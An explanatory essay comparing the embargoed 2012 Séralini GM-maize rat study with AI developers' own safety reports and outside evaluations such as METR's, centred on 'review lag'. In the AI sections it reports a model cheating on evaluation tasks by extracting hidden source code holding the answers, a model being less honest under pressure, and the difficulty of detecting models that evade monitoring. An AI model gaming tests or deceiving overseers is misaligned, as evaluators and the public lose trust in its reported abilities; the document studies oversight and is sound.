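# Safety studies released to the press before independent review: the Séralini case and AI developers' own safety reports

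## Embargoes, sponsors and safety reports: the terms and the question

"Science by press conference" is a usually disparaging name for announcing research to the news media before other scientists have examined it. Spyros Andreopoulos, a public affairs officer at Stanford University's medical school, coined the phrase in 1980, in a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine* about the publicity practices of young biotechnology companies. In a notorious example from 1989, the chemists Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann called a press conference to announce cold fusion. Early publicity is sometimes the right choice. During the SARS outbreak, researchers told the media many of their findings before any journal had printed them. But a safety claim can change what people buy, or how they vote, before anyone outside the project can judge whether it is sound.

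In September 2012 the French biologist Gilles-Éric Séralini and colleagues published a study linking genetically modified (GM) maize to tumours in rats. They had given selected journalists early access on condition that the journalists consulted no other scientists before publication. AI developers now publish safety reports on their own models, often on the day a model launches. How far does publicity precede independent scrutiny in each case, and which disclosure rules would limit that gap?

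The two cases differ in important ways. The rat study's funding came through a body critical of GM crops, and the study warned of harm, while AI developers pay for their own reports, most of which are reassuring. The rat study had also passed a journal's peer review, which developers' reports normally skip. Its researchers did not control all access to the maize, whereas a developer decides who may examine an unreleased model.

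### Embargoes

An embargo is an agreement that lets journalists see material early if they publish nothing about it before a set time. Springer Nature's *Information for press and public information officers*, which covers *Nature* and its sister titles, describes the usual sequence at a scientific journal. About a week before publication, the press office sends registered journalists a summary and gives them access to the full paper on a password-protected site. The journalists read it, question the authors and write their stories, which they hold until the embargo ends. Springer Nature has removed journalists who published early from its list.

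Science reporters adopted embargoes in the 1920s, according to the journalist Charles Seife in Scientific American's *How the FDA Manipulates the Media*. With a common release time, they could spend longer on a story without fearing that a rival would publish first. Institutions later found that they could also use embargoes to manage the timing of coverage.

An ordinary embargo lets journalists seek outside comment. PLOS's *Embargo Policy* allows them to show an unpublished paper to experts in the field if they mark it with the embargo date and time and make sure the experts also observe the embargo. PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, has made the same exception. The Council of Science Editors goes further in *Responsibilities to the Media*, advising journals to refer reporters to suitable experts.

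A reporter who covers many sciences can seldom judge a paper's methods alone, and the authors are poor judges of their own work. Springer Nature objects to premature release partly because it leaves journalists unable to get informed reactions from independent researchers. *Embargos and confidentiality*, by the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2012), calls an unaffiliated opinion an essential check on exaggerated press releases. When an embargo works, the first story the public reads includes criticism or endorsement from somebody with no stake in the result.

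A close-hold embargo removes that check by forbidding journalists to seek outside comment before it lifts. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) imposed one in January 2011 on an early look at its rules for medical devices. Health journalists protested, and that June the agency published a policy that let reporters show embargoed material to third parties who agreed to respect the embargo. Scientific American later obtained documents showing that the FDA returned to close-hold briefings in 2014, including one on a public health advertising campaign. Among the news organisations that ran that story the next day, Seife found only two, NPR and CNN, with any reaction from outside the agency, and both had it hours after the first reports.

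Such agreements are hard to count because neither side has much reason to reveal them. The *New York Times* revealed the FDA's 2014 practice in a story about electronic cigarettes, mentioning in one sentence that officials had required reporters not to talk to industry or public health groups until the formal release (quoted in Society of Environmental Journalists, 2016).

An official at the US Chemical Safety Board, which released a report under a close-hold embargo in 2014, said that the aim was a more orderly process, and a reporter's calls can indeed give away an announcement. Another case from that year shows the drawback more clearly. When the Harvard-Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics announced signals of gravitational waves from the early universe, it restricted reporters to scientists who had already seen the papers. Its list of approved names included theoreticians but no experimentalists.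 The team had actually detected cosmic dust, a flaw that, in Seife's view, only an experimentalist was likely to notice. We can't know whether an experimentalist would have noticed it during a call from a reporter, but the embargo kept reporters from calling one.

### Peer review and sponsors

Peer review happens earlier, and somebody else runs it. A journal editor sends a manuscript to a few specialists, who advise on whether the methods suit the question, whether the analysis is sound and whether the conclusions follow. They do not repeat the experiment and often do not see the raw data, so they are better able to catch a weak design or an overdrawn conclusion than a recording error or fraud. Séralini's paper passed peer review at the journal *Food and Chemical Toxicology*, which later retracted it.

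The reviewers' reports also tend to stay private. Springer Nature, for example, expects authors to keep the details of the process confidential. A journalist therefore learns that a paper passed review, but not how narrowly or over whose objections. Outside comment under an embargo partly makes up for this by giving the journalist a named person's account of what is wrong with the paper.

The sponsor is whoever pays for a study, whether a company, a campaign group or a public body. Sponsors can influence which question a team studies and whether unwelcome results are published. In AI, one company is often the sponsor, the product's maker and the report's author. A self-commissioned safety report is one that the product's maker writes, or pays for and controls.

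### System cards and outside checks

The most common self-commissioned report in AI is the system card, in which a developer describes a model's abilities, risks and safety tests, usually at launch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, carries the date 1 September 2026 and runs to more than 200 pages. It covers seven areas:

- evaluations of catastrophic risk under the company's own policy
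- cyber abilities
- safeguards against harmful requests
- safety when the model acts as an agent
- alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developer intends
- the model's own welfare
- general capabilities

Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in-house and used external testers for some. The document includes unfavorable findings, for instance that the model is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, but Anthropic chose what to test and what to publish.

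System cards also change after launch. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists addenda for updated models beside the original cards. Some developers also publish risk reports, in which they argue that the danger from their models as a group stays below some level. Anthropic's August 2026 report was 186 pages long and covered February to July, according to a blog post about it, rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

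An outside evaluator is an organisation separate from the developer that tests a model or reviews the developer's evidence. Among the best known is METR, a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents. According to its *About METR* page, it is funded by donations, takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of the leading developers. It does use large amounts of free access to their models, but its dependence on developers is clearer from its evaluations. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 since March 2023, of which 12 were partnerships with the developer. METR did the other three without company involvement, all on Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download.

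People often call any outside check an "audit". Three different activities go under that name, and they support different conclusions.

Testing means running the model. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using a suite of software tasks to estimate its "time horizon". This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which the model succeeds half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting those attempts as failures gave a horizon of about 11 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR treated none of its estimates as robust and relied on other evidence to judge that the model was below OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement. Testing therefore produces first-hand results that still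 need interpretation. METR added that tests before launch cannot establish whether models are learning to evade a company's monitoring, because that would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

In a review of evidence, an outside reviewer examines the developer's argument and may not test the model. METR (2026) reviewed one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report this way in May. In that section, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR found that a staff survey on model use provided little evidence either way, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but only because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own tests. On the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed.

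In an audit, an independent body verifies a developer's claims against non-public evidence, to a stated standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of what that would involve. It uses "evaluation" for measuring or analysing the properties of a system or company, and "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true. An audit can include both, and it covers the company's practices and decision-making as well as its models. The paper proposes four levels of assurance. The first corresponds to the best of current practice, in which the auditor relies heavily on what the company says. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. The definitions are useful even though several of the paper's authors work for evaluators, including METR, and so have a professional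 interest in seeing audits spread.

In a statement on its early work, METR wrote that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. It had worked under non-disclosure agreements, with no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody had formally expected its findings to inform the decision to release. It also lacked adequate access, and in OpenAI's case it never saw the final version of the model. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it more access to non-public information and more editorial independence than it had in earlier engagements. But METR still warned readers not to treat its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked some conclusions.

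### Review lag

Review lag is the time between the first publicity for a claim and the first published assessment by an outsider who has seen the evidence. Measuring it takes a timeline of four events. Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 supplies an example, with dates from METR (2026):

1. First publicity, when the claim reaches the public. The first version of Anthropic's report carries the date 11 February 2026.
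2. Release of the evidence, when outsiders can examine what the claim rests on. This may coincide with the first publicity, come later or never fully happen. Here METR received an unredacted version of the report that the public did not.
3. First outside assessment. METR published its review on 12 March, which makes the review lag 29 days.
4. Correction or confirmation. METR had received a revised report on 3 March, before its review came out, and expected Anthropic to update the public version along the same lines.

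Other reports were public for longer before an outside review appeared. The section of the February risk report that METR found inadequate had been public for at least 69 days when METR's review appeared on 8 May. Anthropic released its August report on the 14th, and METR's *Updates* page dates its review of the misalignment section to 20 October and its review of the automated research section to 5 November. If those were the first outside assessments, the lags were 67 and 83 days. On 1 September, seven weeks before the misalignment review appeared, Anthropic issued a system card that cites the August report to support its rating of alignment risk.

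What counts as having "seen the evidence" is a judgement call that can change the result considerably. The post on rud.is appeared one day after the August report, so the lag would be a single day if any informed reading of the public text counted. The stricter rule fits better, because much of the support for a developer's conclusion can lie in material the company has not published. A scientific paper, however, should set out its methods and results, so an expert who has read all of it can count as an outside assessor even without the raw data. Confidential peer reviews do not count, since the public never sees them. An expert's comment in the first news story does count, so an ordinary embargo can reduce the lag to zero, while a close-hold embargo cannot.

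The measure captures speed but not quality, and a hurried assessment based on partial access may be worth less than a thorough one two months later.

Timelines alone are not enough to determine which rules would help. Case reports, such as the history of the rat study, show how publicity gets ahead of review, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because people remember notorious cases for having gone badly. Estimating the frequency requires statistical studies of many papers or press releases, which seldom reveal what happened in any single case. Checking whether a particular safety claim held up requires re-tests, in which outsiders test the same product again.

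## How the 2012 rat study was released to journalists

Séralini's team worked on the rat study in secret for two years and published it on 19 September 2012 in *Food and Chemical Toxicology*. Some of the rats had eaten NK603, a maize that the American company Monsanto modified to survive its weedkiller Roundup. Others had drunk water containing Roundup. According to the paper, both groups developed more tumours and died earlier than the control rats. Independent reviewers later rejected those conclusions, but the first journalists to read the paper had no outside reviews to consult and had promised not to ask for any.

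### Money and publicity

The study cost about €3.2 million, according to Butler, in *Rat Study Sparks Furor over Genetically Modified Foods*, a news story of 25 September. Its sponsor was CRIIGEN, a French non-profit that offers what it calls "counter-expertise" on GM crops and pesticides. Séralini headed its scientific board. But CRIIGEN put in little money of its own. At a parliamentary hearing on 9 October, which the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 3* (2012) records, Séralini gave this breakdown:

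- about €2 million from Ceres, an association whose members include representatives of some fifty small and medium-sized firms
- €1 million from a foundation, the Fondation pour le progrès de l'homme
- €100,000 from the research ministry, out of a senator's allowance of public money
- €150,000 from CRIIGEN, which covered the extra work when the rats developed more tumours than expected

Séralini said Ceres had a charter that excluded biotechnology and pesticide companies, though the team did not know all its members. The team had first asked INRA, the state agricultural research institute, which refused, and then turned to associations, foundations and food businesses, including the supermarket chain Auchan. According to Séralini, retailers had wanted more openness about testing since the mad cow crisis because a 1998 law made them answerable for what they sold.

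Jump (2012) reports in *Research intelligence* that the Sustainable Food Trust, a British organisation, handled the press but said CRIIGEN had dictated the terms of the embargo under which reporters could see the results.

According to AOCS's *Swift response to paper on feeding GMO corn, glyphosate*, Séralini presented the paper at a press conference on 19 September, and his book about the experiment, *Tous cobayes!* ("All guinea pigs!"), came out on 26 September. A film and a television documentary accompanied the book. A CRIIGEN spokesman denied that the group had timed the paper to coincide with the book. The dates alone don't show whether the timing was deliberate, since a book about an experiment has to follow the results. But one magazine obtained the paper through the book's publisher, so publicity for the two was connected.

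### An exclusive for one magazine

Guillaume Malaurie, a reporter for the general news weekly *Nouvel Observateur*, described how he obtained the study in a volume edited by Arnold and Huet, *Le journalisme scientifique dans les controverses* (2014). He heard about it in the last weeks before publication from Corinne Lepage, a former environment minister and CRIIGEN's honorary president, who had a book of her own coming out. Malaurie contacted Séralini's publisher and then visited Séralini in Caen. Séralini gave him the paper on condition that he reveal nothing before the journal published it. Both men wanted the embargo, Séralini because he feared that early disclosure would invalidate the paper, and Malaurie because he wanted the exclusive.

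Malaurie denies that Séralini staged a media operation and remembers the people around CRIIGEN as rather disorganised, with no worked-out press plan. He also saw no duty to consult other scientists, because he was not a science journalist and a journal's reviewers had already accepted the paper. He was mistaken to treat peer review as a substitute for outside comment, because reviewers' objections stay private. He learned only afterwards that the reviewers had noticed the small number of rats and approved the paper anyway. Under an ordinary embargo, he could have asked a toxicologist about the number of rats.

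The magazine ran a seven-page feature headed "Yes, GMOs are poisons". *Gilles-Éric Séralini ou la transgression des médiations « traditionnelles » du savoir ?* (Allard-Huver, 2020) describes four parts, only one of which was a report on the study. The others were an interview with Séralini and extracts from his book and Lepage's. Malaurie now calls the cover too categorical and a mistake, though he points out that his article ended with a call to repeat the experiment. The French deputy Jean-Yves Le Déaut objected in the same volume that even if NK603 had proved dangerous, that would not have made GM crops in general poisonous.

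### The confidentiality agreement

Other journalists had far less time. The BBC received its offer the day before the press conference, according to an update to *From Darwinius to GMOs* (Zimmer, 2012). *Nature*, which was not among the chosen outlets, saw a copy of the agreement that each journalist had to sign. The agreement barred them from discussing the paper with other scientists before the embargo expired, an arrangement known as a close-hold embargo. If early disclosure put the publication in doubt, the journalist would have to refund the study's cost, given in the agreement as "several million euros".

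Under a literal reading of the clause, the penalty applied only if a leak endangered publication. Few reporters would risk several million euros on that distinction. At an ordinary journal, a reporter who breaks an embargo loses access to future papers. Rachel Mulot, of the magazine *Sciences et Avenir*, told Arnold and Huet's contributors that some researchers who study human fossils also give finished stories to chosen journalists under embargo, but without a fine.

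Nobody has published a list of those who signed the confidentiality agreement. The news agencies AFP and Reuters apparently accepted the terms, according to CJR's *Press digs into anti-GMO study* (2012). *Le Monde* reported that it had agreed to keep the paper confidential. The BBC's reporter Jonathan Amos explained in a comment on Zimmer's article that the BBC had refused. The BBC's own story described the agreement but didn't mention the refusal. The agencies' early stories also mentioned the agreement, and Ivan Oransky, who runs the blog Embargo Watch, pieced together what had happened from these reports. Readers of those stories therefore had some warning that something was missing, but they couldn't learn from it what a toxicologist would have said.

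The paper was due to be published at 2 p.m. on 19 September. The day before, several uneasy reporters tipped off the Science Media Centre in London, which supplies journalists with comments from scientists. They had no copy to share and knew only that the paper described harm to rodents from GM maize. A French magazine then broke the embargo, according to Tom Sheldon's account of the Centre's part in the affair. Sheldon does not name the magazine, but it was probably the *Nouvel Observateur*, whose feature appeared a few hours before the paper. Allard-Huver attributes the timing to an accident of the magazine's schedule.

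The breach gave critics extra hours to read the paper. Campaigners later complained that the scientists the Centre quoted had spent only three hours on it. Sheldon replied that the embargo would have left them even less time. The review lag in Britain, as defined earlier, was therefore a day at most. The secrecy could give the authors only a short head start, but news organisations write their first stories in those hours.

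### First coverage in France and Britain

Allard-Huver found about 465 mentions of the study in French and international titles, in print and online, in its first week. Fiona Fox, chief executive of the Science Media Centre, told Jump that it was "front-page news everywhere" in France. In Britain, by her count, the only newspapers to run it in print were the *Daily Mail*, the *Daily Telegraph* and the *Financial Times*. The last two used quotations from the Centre. Fox had also heard that several television programmes dropped the story after reading the quotations.

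Even after outside comment arrived, a reader of the *Mail*'s story could miss it. The doubts came in the last three of 22 paragraphs, where a plant scientist said that there were too few rats for any meaningful conclusion. The story also quoted Michael Antoniou of King's College London, who sat on CRIIGEN's scientific council and was "shocked" by the health effects.

The same embargo applied in Britain and France, so comparing their coverage cannot isolate its effect. At best, the comparison tests how a rapid supply of criticism affects coverage once an embargo ends. Sheldon comes close to treating it as an experiment in which only Britain had outside comment, crediting the Centre's quotations for coverage that was "far better than in France". It is a poor test even of that, because the authors were French, a French magazine had the exclusive, and a former French minister was promoting a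 book on the subject. Editors in Paris would probably have given the story more space whatever British toxicologists thought of it.

The comparison also comes from an interested party. The Centre supplied the critical quotations, counted the resulting stories and presented the count as evidence that it was doing its job. According to the journalist Joanna Blythman, quoted by the anti-GM campaign group GMWatch, the Centre takes part of its funding from chemical, pharmaceutical and biotechnology companies. Blythman wrote that it first issued comments from eight scientists and introduced them only by their universities, although seven of them either promoted GM food or had worked with or taken money from biotechnology companies.

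Fox denied picking supporters of GM crops, and Sheldon says the Centre approached more than fifty academics and published every reply, all of them critical. Both accounts could be true. If eight of fifty answered in time, they may well have been the ones with the firmest views or the closest ties to the field. The fact that the first replies all agreed was therefore weaker evidence than it looked. That doesn't make their criticisms wrong, and food safety agencies soon raised many of the same ones.

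*Sciences et Avenir* ran into the same problem in France. It belonged to the same group as the *Nouvel Observateur* but had no early access, so Mulot and two colleagues waited for the embargo to end before seeking comment. A toxicologist told them that a commission of inquiry should go to Séralini's laboratory. Days later, Séralini objected that the toxicologist had authorised NK603 in France. The reporters went back to the toxicologist, who explained how he had helped companies design the tests for NK603. Readers needed both the criticism and this background on the critic, and gathering both took several days.

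American coverage varied widely. CJR found sceptical stories in the *Washington Post*, the *San Francisco Chronicle*, NPR and CBS News, and credulous ones from McClatchy and the New York *Daily News*. The *New York Times* left the criticisms to the end. Many reporters had the Science Media Centre's list of comments by then. All these outlets had access to outside comment, but some made little use of it.

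### The case for secrecy

Defenders of the agreement mainly worried that opponents would stop the paper or discredit it before anyone could read it. The Sustainable Food Trust told Jump that any leak might have jeopardised publication.

GMWatch describes earlier cases of pressure on scientists who studied GM crops. In 1998, Árpád Pusztai of the Rowett Research Institute in Aberdeen claimed that GM potatoes stunted rats' growth and weakened their immune systems. When word got out that *The Lancet* would publish the work, a British newspaper wrongly reported that it had failed peer review. A leading member of the Royal Society then threatened the journal's editor with personal consequences, according to the *Guardian*. Ignacio Chapela, who reported that modified genes had spread into local Mexican maize, came under attack after details of his research got out early. The entomologist Bruce Tabashnik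 said that a Dow employee had warned him of legal action if he cited the company's data.

Séralini's book also discusses Pusztai and Chapela. In October 2012 the scientists' network ENSSER (2012) described the reaction to the rat study as another such orchestrated campaign. Séralini told the deputies that, by his team's count, 80% of the critics who spoke out quickly had ties to industry or to the product's authorisation.

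Later evidence partly supports the fear. According to Allard-Huver, documents from American lawsuits against Monsanto show that the company urged scientists to write to *Food and Chemical Toxicology* and pressed for a retraction. They also show that the journal's editor was a consultant for Monsanto at the time. But that pressure came after publication, when no embargo could have prevented it.

The precedents also help the defence less than they seem to. *The Lancet* eventually published Pusztai's paper, and *Nature* published Chapela's. Malaurie told Allard-Huver that Pusztai's error, as Séralini saw it, was to discuss results on television before publishing them. That is a reason for researchers to stay quiet until a paper is ready, but it doesn't justify stopping a reporter from showing an accepted paper to a toxicologist the day before it appears, when there is hardly any time to block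 publication. The argument is stronger for the weeks when Malaurie held the paper. Even then, the team could have let outside experts read it under the same embargo, as other publishers do, though researchers who regarded most experts in the field as compromised would have seen this as the risk they wanted to avoid.

GMWatch also argues that the study would have received less of a hearing without the agreement, since the Science Media Centre persuaded newsrooms to drop the story even with it in force. This defence is more candid than the one about leaks, but it concedes the critics' main point, that the agreement served to keep criticism out of the first stories. Preventing leaks would have required only that everyone who read the paper keep quiet until a set time.

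*Conflicts of interests, confidentiality and censorship in health risk assessment* (Séralini, Mesnage and colleagues, 2014) rejects as false a claim by hostile scientists that journalists had agreed "not to engage in fact-checking". The claim is literally false, because the terms that *Nature* described left reporters free to check the figures against the paper or question the authors. But fact-checking a toxicology paper mostly means asking an independent toxicologist, because a general reporter cannot tell whether ten rats per group are enough or whether this strain of rat often develops tumours anyway.

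### The replies

Zimmer, a science journalist, blamed the reporters as much as the researchers, and told colleagues to refuse any such offer. Zimmer thought the tactic works because early coverage fixes people's impressions, even if a better story emerges later. An editorial in *Nature* similarly complained that criticism was missing from the first round of stories, which people are most likely to remember. Boing Boing's *Authors of study linking GM corn with rat tumors manipulated media to* (2012) explained that competition makes refusal hard, because an outlet that waits for outside comment looks slow. It therefore publishes when the embargo lifts, with only what the researchers chose to supply.

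Vice's *A great study on science mixing terribly with PR machines* quotes Oransky calling the arrangement an "outrageous abuse of the embargo system". Oransky added that scientists who care about science rather than scoring political points should welcome outside scrutiny.

Some critics overstated how new the condition was. *A Closer Look at GE Corn Findings* (Nicole, 2012) calls it "unheard-of", but Zimmer recalls that when researchers unveiled a fossil primate in New York in 2009, the only reporter to see the paper early had to sign a confidentiality agreement with a television production company. The US Food and Drug Administration's close-hold embargo of 2011 also predated the rat study. The damages clause does seem to have been unusual.

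French scientific bodies also objected. *Nature* reported that in early October the ethics committee of the CNRS, the national research centre, criticised the publicity campaign as no way to conduct a serious and impartial discussion among scientists. It also told scientists in disputed fields that they had a duty to announce their findings responsibly. On 19 October six national academies issued a joint opinion (recorded under one of them, the Académie nationale de pharmacie, 2012). *Le jugement sévère de six académies*, in Le Quotidien du Médecin, reports that they called orchestrating a scientist's fame a grave fault when it helps to spread fears not based on any established conclusion. They also thought that the media campaign gave Séralini a particular reason to publish his full methods in the journal's online annex, which had room for them.

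At the October hearing, the opposition deputy Bernard Accoyer contrasted the rat study with the case of physicists who believed they had measured neutrinos travelling faster than light. They asked colleagues around the world for help, and within weeks the result turned out to be an artefact. Séralini answered that the comparison made no sense because no immediate economic interests depended on the speed of light. That fairly describes the pressure on the rat study, but money at stake on both sides is also a reason to want more outside readers. Another deputy, Philippe Martin, replied that seed companies had imposed far greater secrecy on field trials in his own district. He may well have been right, but the companies' secrecy did not help anyone judge the rat study.

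### Political effects

Governments responded within days. Butler reported that by 25 September the French prime minister, Jean-Marc Ayrault, had said France would press for a Europe-wide ban on the maize if the results were confirmed. French ministers asked two national agencies to examine the study and report by 20 October, and the European Commission asked the European Food Safety Authority to examine it too.

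On 25 September, six days after publication, Russia's consumer protection agency suspended imports of NK603 before checking the study's findings. Two weeks later, Séralini told the deputies that Russia had banned GMOs, although the suspension was temporary and covered only one type of maize. He mentioned it to show that the results had reached countries where there was no publicity plan. They had, but international news agencies distribute stories across borders, and at least two of those agencies had apparently accepted the team's terms.

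Californians learned of the study during the campaign over Proposition 37, which would have required labels on most foods with GM ingredients. The measure's backers took up the study despite the criticism, CJR noted, citing a *Los Angeles Times* report. Voters narrowly rejected the measure on 6 November, seven weeks after the press conference. In a letter that Séralini and colleagues quote, Richard Goodman, a former Monsanto employee, complained to the journal that the study was having "HUGE impacts" on trade, consumer confidence and state labelling votes. Nobody has shown how many votes the study changed, though people on both sides had reason to think the number was large.

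Scientists outside CRIIGEN also wanted some of the consequences. Safety tests on GM crops usually lasted 90 days at most, and the French food safety agency, which did not accept Séralini's conclusions, agreed that longer studies were needed. The European Union planned to spend about €3 million on a new assessment of NK603, and in the summer of 2013 France offered €2.5 million for a study covering rats' whole lives, according to Mulot. Malaurie therefore does not regret publishing. Jean Foyer, a CNRS researcher writing in the same volume, asks whether it was necessary to break the rules of good conduct in science and the media to get Europe to revise its risk assessment methods. The publicity probably helped to obtain the money for longer studies, but it does not seem to have required the ban on outside comment, since the tumour photographs and the claim itself would have drawn attention anyway.

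Kenya's response lasted longest. In November 2012 its cabinet banned imports of GM food, partly because of the rat study. Doubts about GM food in Kenya predated the study, so it cannot fully explain what followed. The government lifted the ban in October 2022, almost nine years after the journal retracted the paper.

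## What independent reviewers found in the rat study, and when

Outside scientists began objecting to the size of the rat study on the day it came out, and this was the main criticism in the first official reviews. Séralini's team published most of the relevant counts, so readers can check the point.

### Design and claims

The team divided 200 Sprague-Dawley rats, half of them female, into groups of ten. For each sex, one control group ate ordinary maize closely related to NK603. The other nine groups received one of the following for two years:

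- NK603 maize, as 11%, 22% or 33% of the feed
- the same proportions of NK603 maize from fields sprayed with Roundup
- ordinary maize, with Roundup in the drinking water at one of three strengths, from a trace allowed in tap water (0.1 parts per billion) to half the strength used in farming (0.5%)

*Republished study* (Séralini, Clair and colleagues, 2014), which reissued the paper with its data, reported that treated females died two to three times as often as control females, and earlier. Treated males had 2.5 to 5.5 times as many liver abnormalities as control males, and blood and urine tests suggested kidney damage in both sexes. The ratios sound large partly because the control numbers were very small. For example, each treated group had between 5 and 11 liver abnormalities, and the controls had 2.

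The tumours attracted most of the attention. By the end, five of the ten control females had mammary tumours. The numbers in the treated groups, also out of ten, were:

| Treatment (females) | Low dose | Middle dose | High dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| NK603 maize | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| NK603 maize sprayed with Roundup | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| Roundup in drinking water | 9 | 10 | 9 |

News media around the world reprinted the paper's photographs of rats with enormous tumours. The photographs included no control rat, although half the control females had tumours too.

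### Group size, strain and dose

In its guidelines for animal tests, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) accepts ten rats per sex per group for a 90-day test, according to Scientific American's *Hyped Genetically Modified Maize Study Faces Growing Scrutiny*. For a two-year test it recommends at least 20 in a toxicity study and at least 50 in a cancer study, or 65 if fewer than half the rats are likely to live that long. Sprague-Dawley rats are prone to tumours, and by the breeder's figures only a third of the males and under half of the females survive to 104 weeks. More than 70% of the same breeder's Wistar Han rats live that long, and they develop fewer tumours.

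Séralini answered that this was a study of general toxicity and that nobody had expected tumours. The team used the same strain of rat as Monsanto's earlier, shorter tests, as the OECD advises. The long-term toxicity guideline specifies 20 rats but requires blood tests on only ten of them, so the team had as much blood data as the guideline demands. That is a reasonable defence of the blood results, but not of the findings on tumours and deaths, which a laboratory following the guideline would have counted in all 20 rats, and it was the tumours that Séralini promoted to the press.

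The effects also did not increase with the dose. The strongest concentration of Roundup in the water was about fifty million times the weakest, yet the total number of mammary tumours fell from 20 at the weakest to 12 at the strongest. The team suggested that Roundup disrupts hormones, and that such effects need not increase with the dose. Some chemicals do behave this way, but the explanation would fit almost any pattern of results, so this pattern can't count as evidence for it.

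Critics also objected that the 2012 paper offered no significance tests for its main claims. The republished version includes a few for tumours. One, which allowed for multiple comparisons, showed significantly more mammary tumours at the lowest dose of Roundup, and others showed a significant difference in tumours between controls and females on 11% GM maize. For deaths, the team gave only the raw figures. The widest of the nine gaps was in a group where seven of ten females had died before the average lifespan of the controls, against two of the ten controls. Fisher's exact test, which suits counts this small, gives a p value of about 0.07, meaning that a gap at least that wide would occur about 7% of the time if the treatment had no effect.

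### What chance can do with ten rats

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that half of all rats develop tumours whatever they eat. The number affected in a group of ten then behaves like the number of heads in ten coin tosses. Of the 1,024 possible sequences, 45 contain exactly eight heads, 10 contain nine and 1 contains ten. The probability of eight or more is therefore 56/1024, or about 5.5%. With nine treated groups, the probability that at least one reaches eight is

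1 − (1 − 0.055)⁹ ≈ 0.40.

A harmless treatment would thus produce at least one alarming group in about 40% of such experiments.

This doesn't fully explain what Séralini's team found, because in five of their nine treated groups, at least eight of the ten females had mammary tumours. If the true rate were one half, that would happen about once in 20,000 experiments. But that rate comes from only ten control rats. Across all ten groups, 77 of 100 females had mammary tumours. If the diets made no difference and the ten controls were chosen at random, five or fewer of them would have tumours about 5% of the time.

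So the table could reflect a real effect or an unusually healthy control group. All nine comparisons use the same ten controls, so they do not confirm one another. If those ten rats were unusually healthy by chance, every treated group would look sick by comparison. A one-in-twenty coincidence is also not very surprising in a study that examined 34 organs and 56 other measurements. The team pointed out that its rats had about three times as many tumours as the females in a much larger series of 1,329, which would suggest a lower natural rate. But in the same passage, it argued that comparisons with historical rats were not relevant, because pollutants in their feed might have raised their tumour rates. Adding more control rats would have been the cheapest way to improve the design, and would have settled much of this.

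### Monsanto's 90-day study

Séralini and colleagues replied that if ten rats per group are too few to show harm, they are certainly too few to show safety. They were criticising Monsanto's own study of NK603, published in 2004. Monsanto fed the maize to groups of 20 Sprague-Dawley rats for 90 days, at 11% or 33% of the diet, and analysed blood from ten rats in each group. It found some statistically significant differences from the controls but dismissed them as not biologically meaningful, and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) accepted that interpretation.

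The statistical part of the reply is correct. If a harm occurs independently in each rat with probability *p*, the probability of seeing no cases in *n* rats is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that still leaves a 5% chance of seeing no cases is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Seeing no cases among 20 rats is compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%, and among ten rats with a rate of up to about 26% (the rule gives 30%, but it is rough for small groups). The rule applies to any series of independent trials, so showing that something happens less than once in a thousand times takes about 3,000 trials without a single case. The task is harder when the harm also occurs naturally, as tumours do.

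But the two studies weren't equally weak, because they measured different things. Young rats have few tumours or kidney diseases to obscure an effect, and a blood value gives more information per rat than a yes-or-no outcome. Steinberg, van der Voet and colleagues (2019), in *Lack of adverse effects in subchronic and chronic toxicity/carcinogenicity studies*, calculated that a 90-day study with 16 rats per group, housed in pairs, can detect a change of about 30% in most standard measurements. Regulators had also compared the composition of NK603 with that of ordinary maize and examined the inserted gene, so their approval did not depend only on rat-feeding studies. None of this could rule out tumours that appear in a rat's second year. Séralini's reply is therefore a good argument for longer and larger studies, but it doesn't make his own result more reliable.

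### The official reviews and the withheld data

In its first assessment, published on 4 October 2012, EFSA found the study's design, analysis and reporting inadequate and saw no need to reopen its evaluation of NK603 (EFSA, 2012). Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment reached a similar conclusion the same week. On 19 October the six French academies dismissed the study as a scientific non-event in the same opinion in which they complained about the publicity.

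EFSA's final review followed on 28 November and took into account separate assessments by agencies in six member states. The national agencies criticised the number of rats, unclear objectives, missing details about the feed and incomplete reporting of results, according to FarmingUK's *EU identifies serious defects in French GM rat study*. Earlier that month, Séralini's team had conceded in a published reply that their figures on tumours and deaths did not allow definite conclusions. EFSA's *Séralini et al. study conclusions not supported by data* noted that this was hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusions.

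EFSA had a stake in the verdict, since it had itself approved the maize, NK603. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, pointed out in *How EFSA dealt with French GM study* that one of the two scientists who reviewed EFSA's first assessment had contributed to its favourable opinion on NK603 in 2003. The group also accused EFSA of holding Séralini to standards it had never applied to Monsanto. A minority of Belgium's experts asked for the NK603 approval to be re-examined with the same critical analysis. Yet Corporate Europe Observatory accepted that the study had too little statistical power for some of its conclusions, and acknowledged that every national agency agreed. Because even this critic conceded the reviewers' main point, their conflicts of interest matter less to the verdict on the rats, though they still matter to whether Monsanto's evidence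 was good enough.

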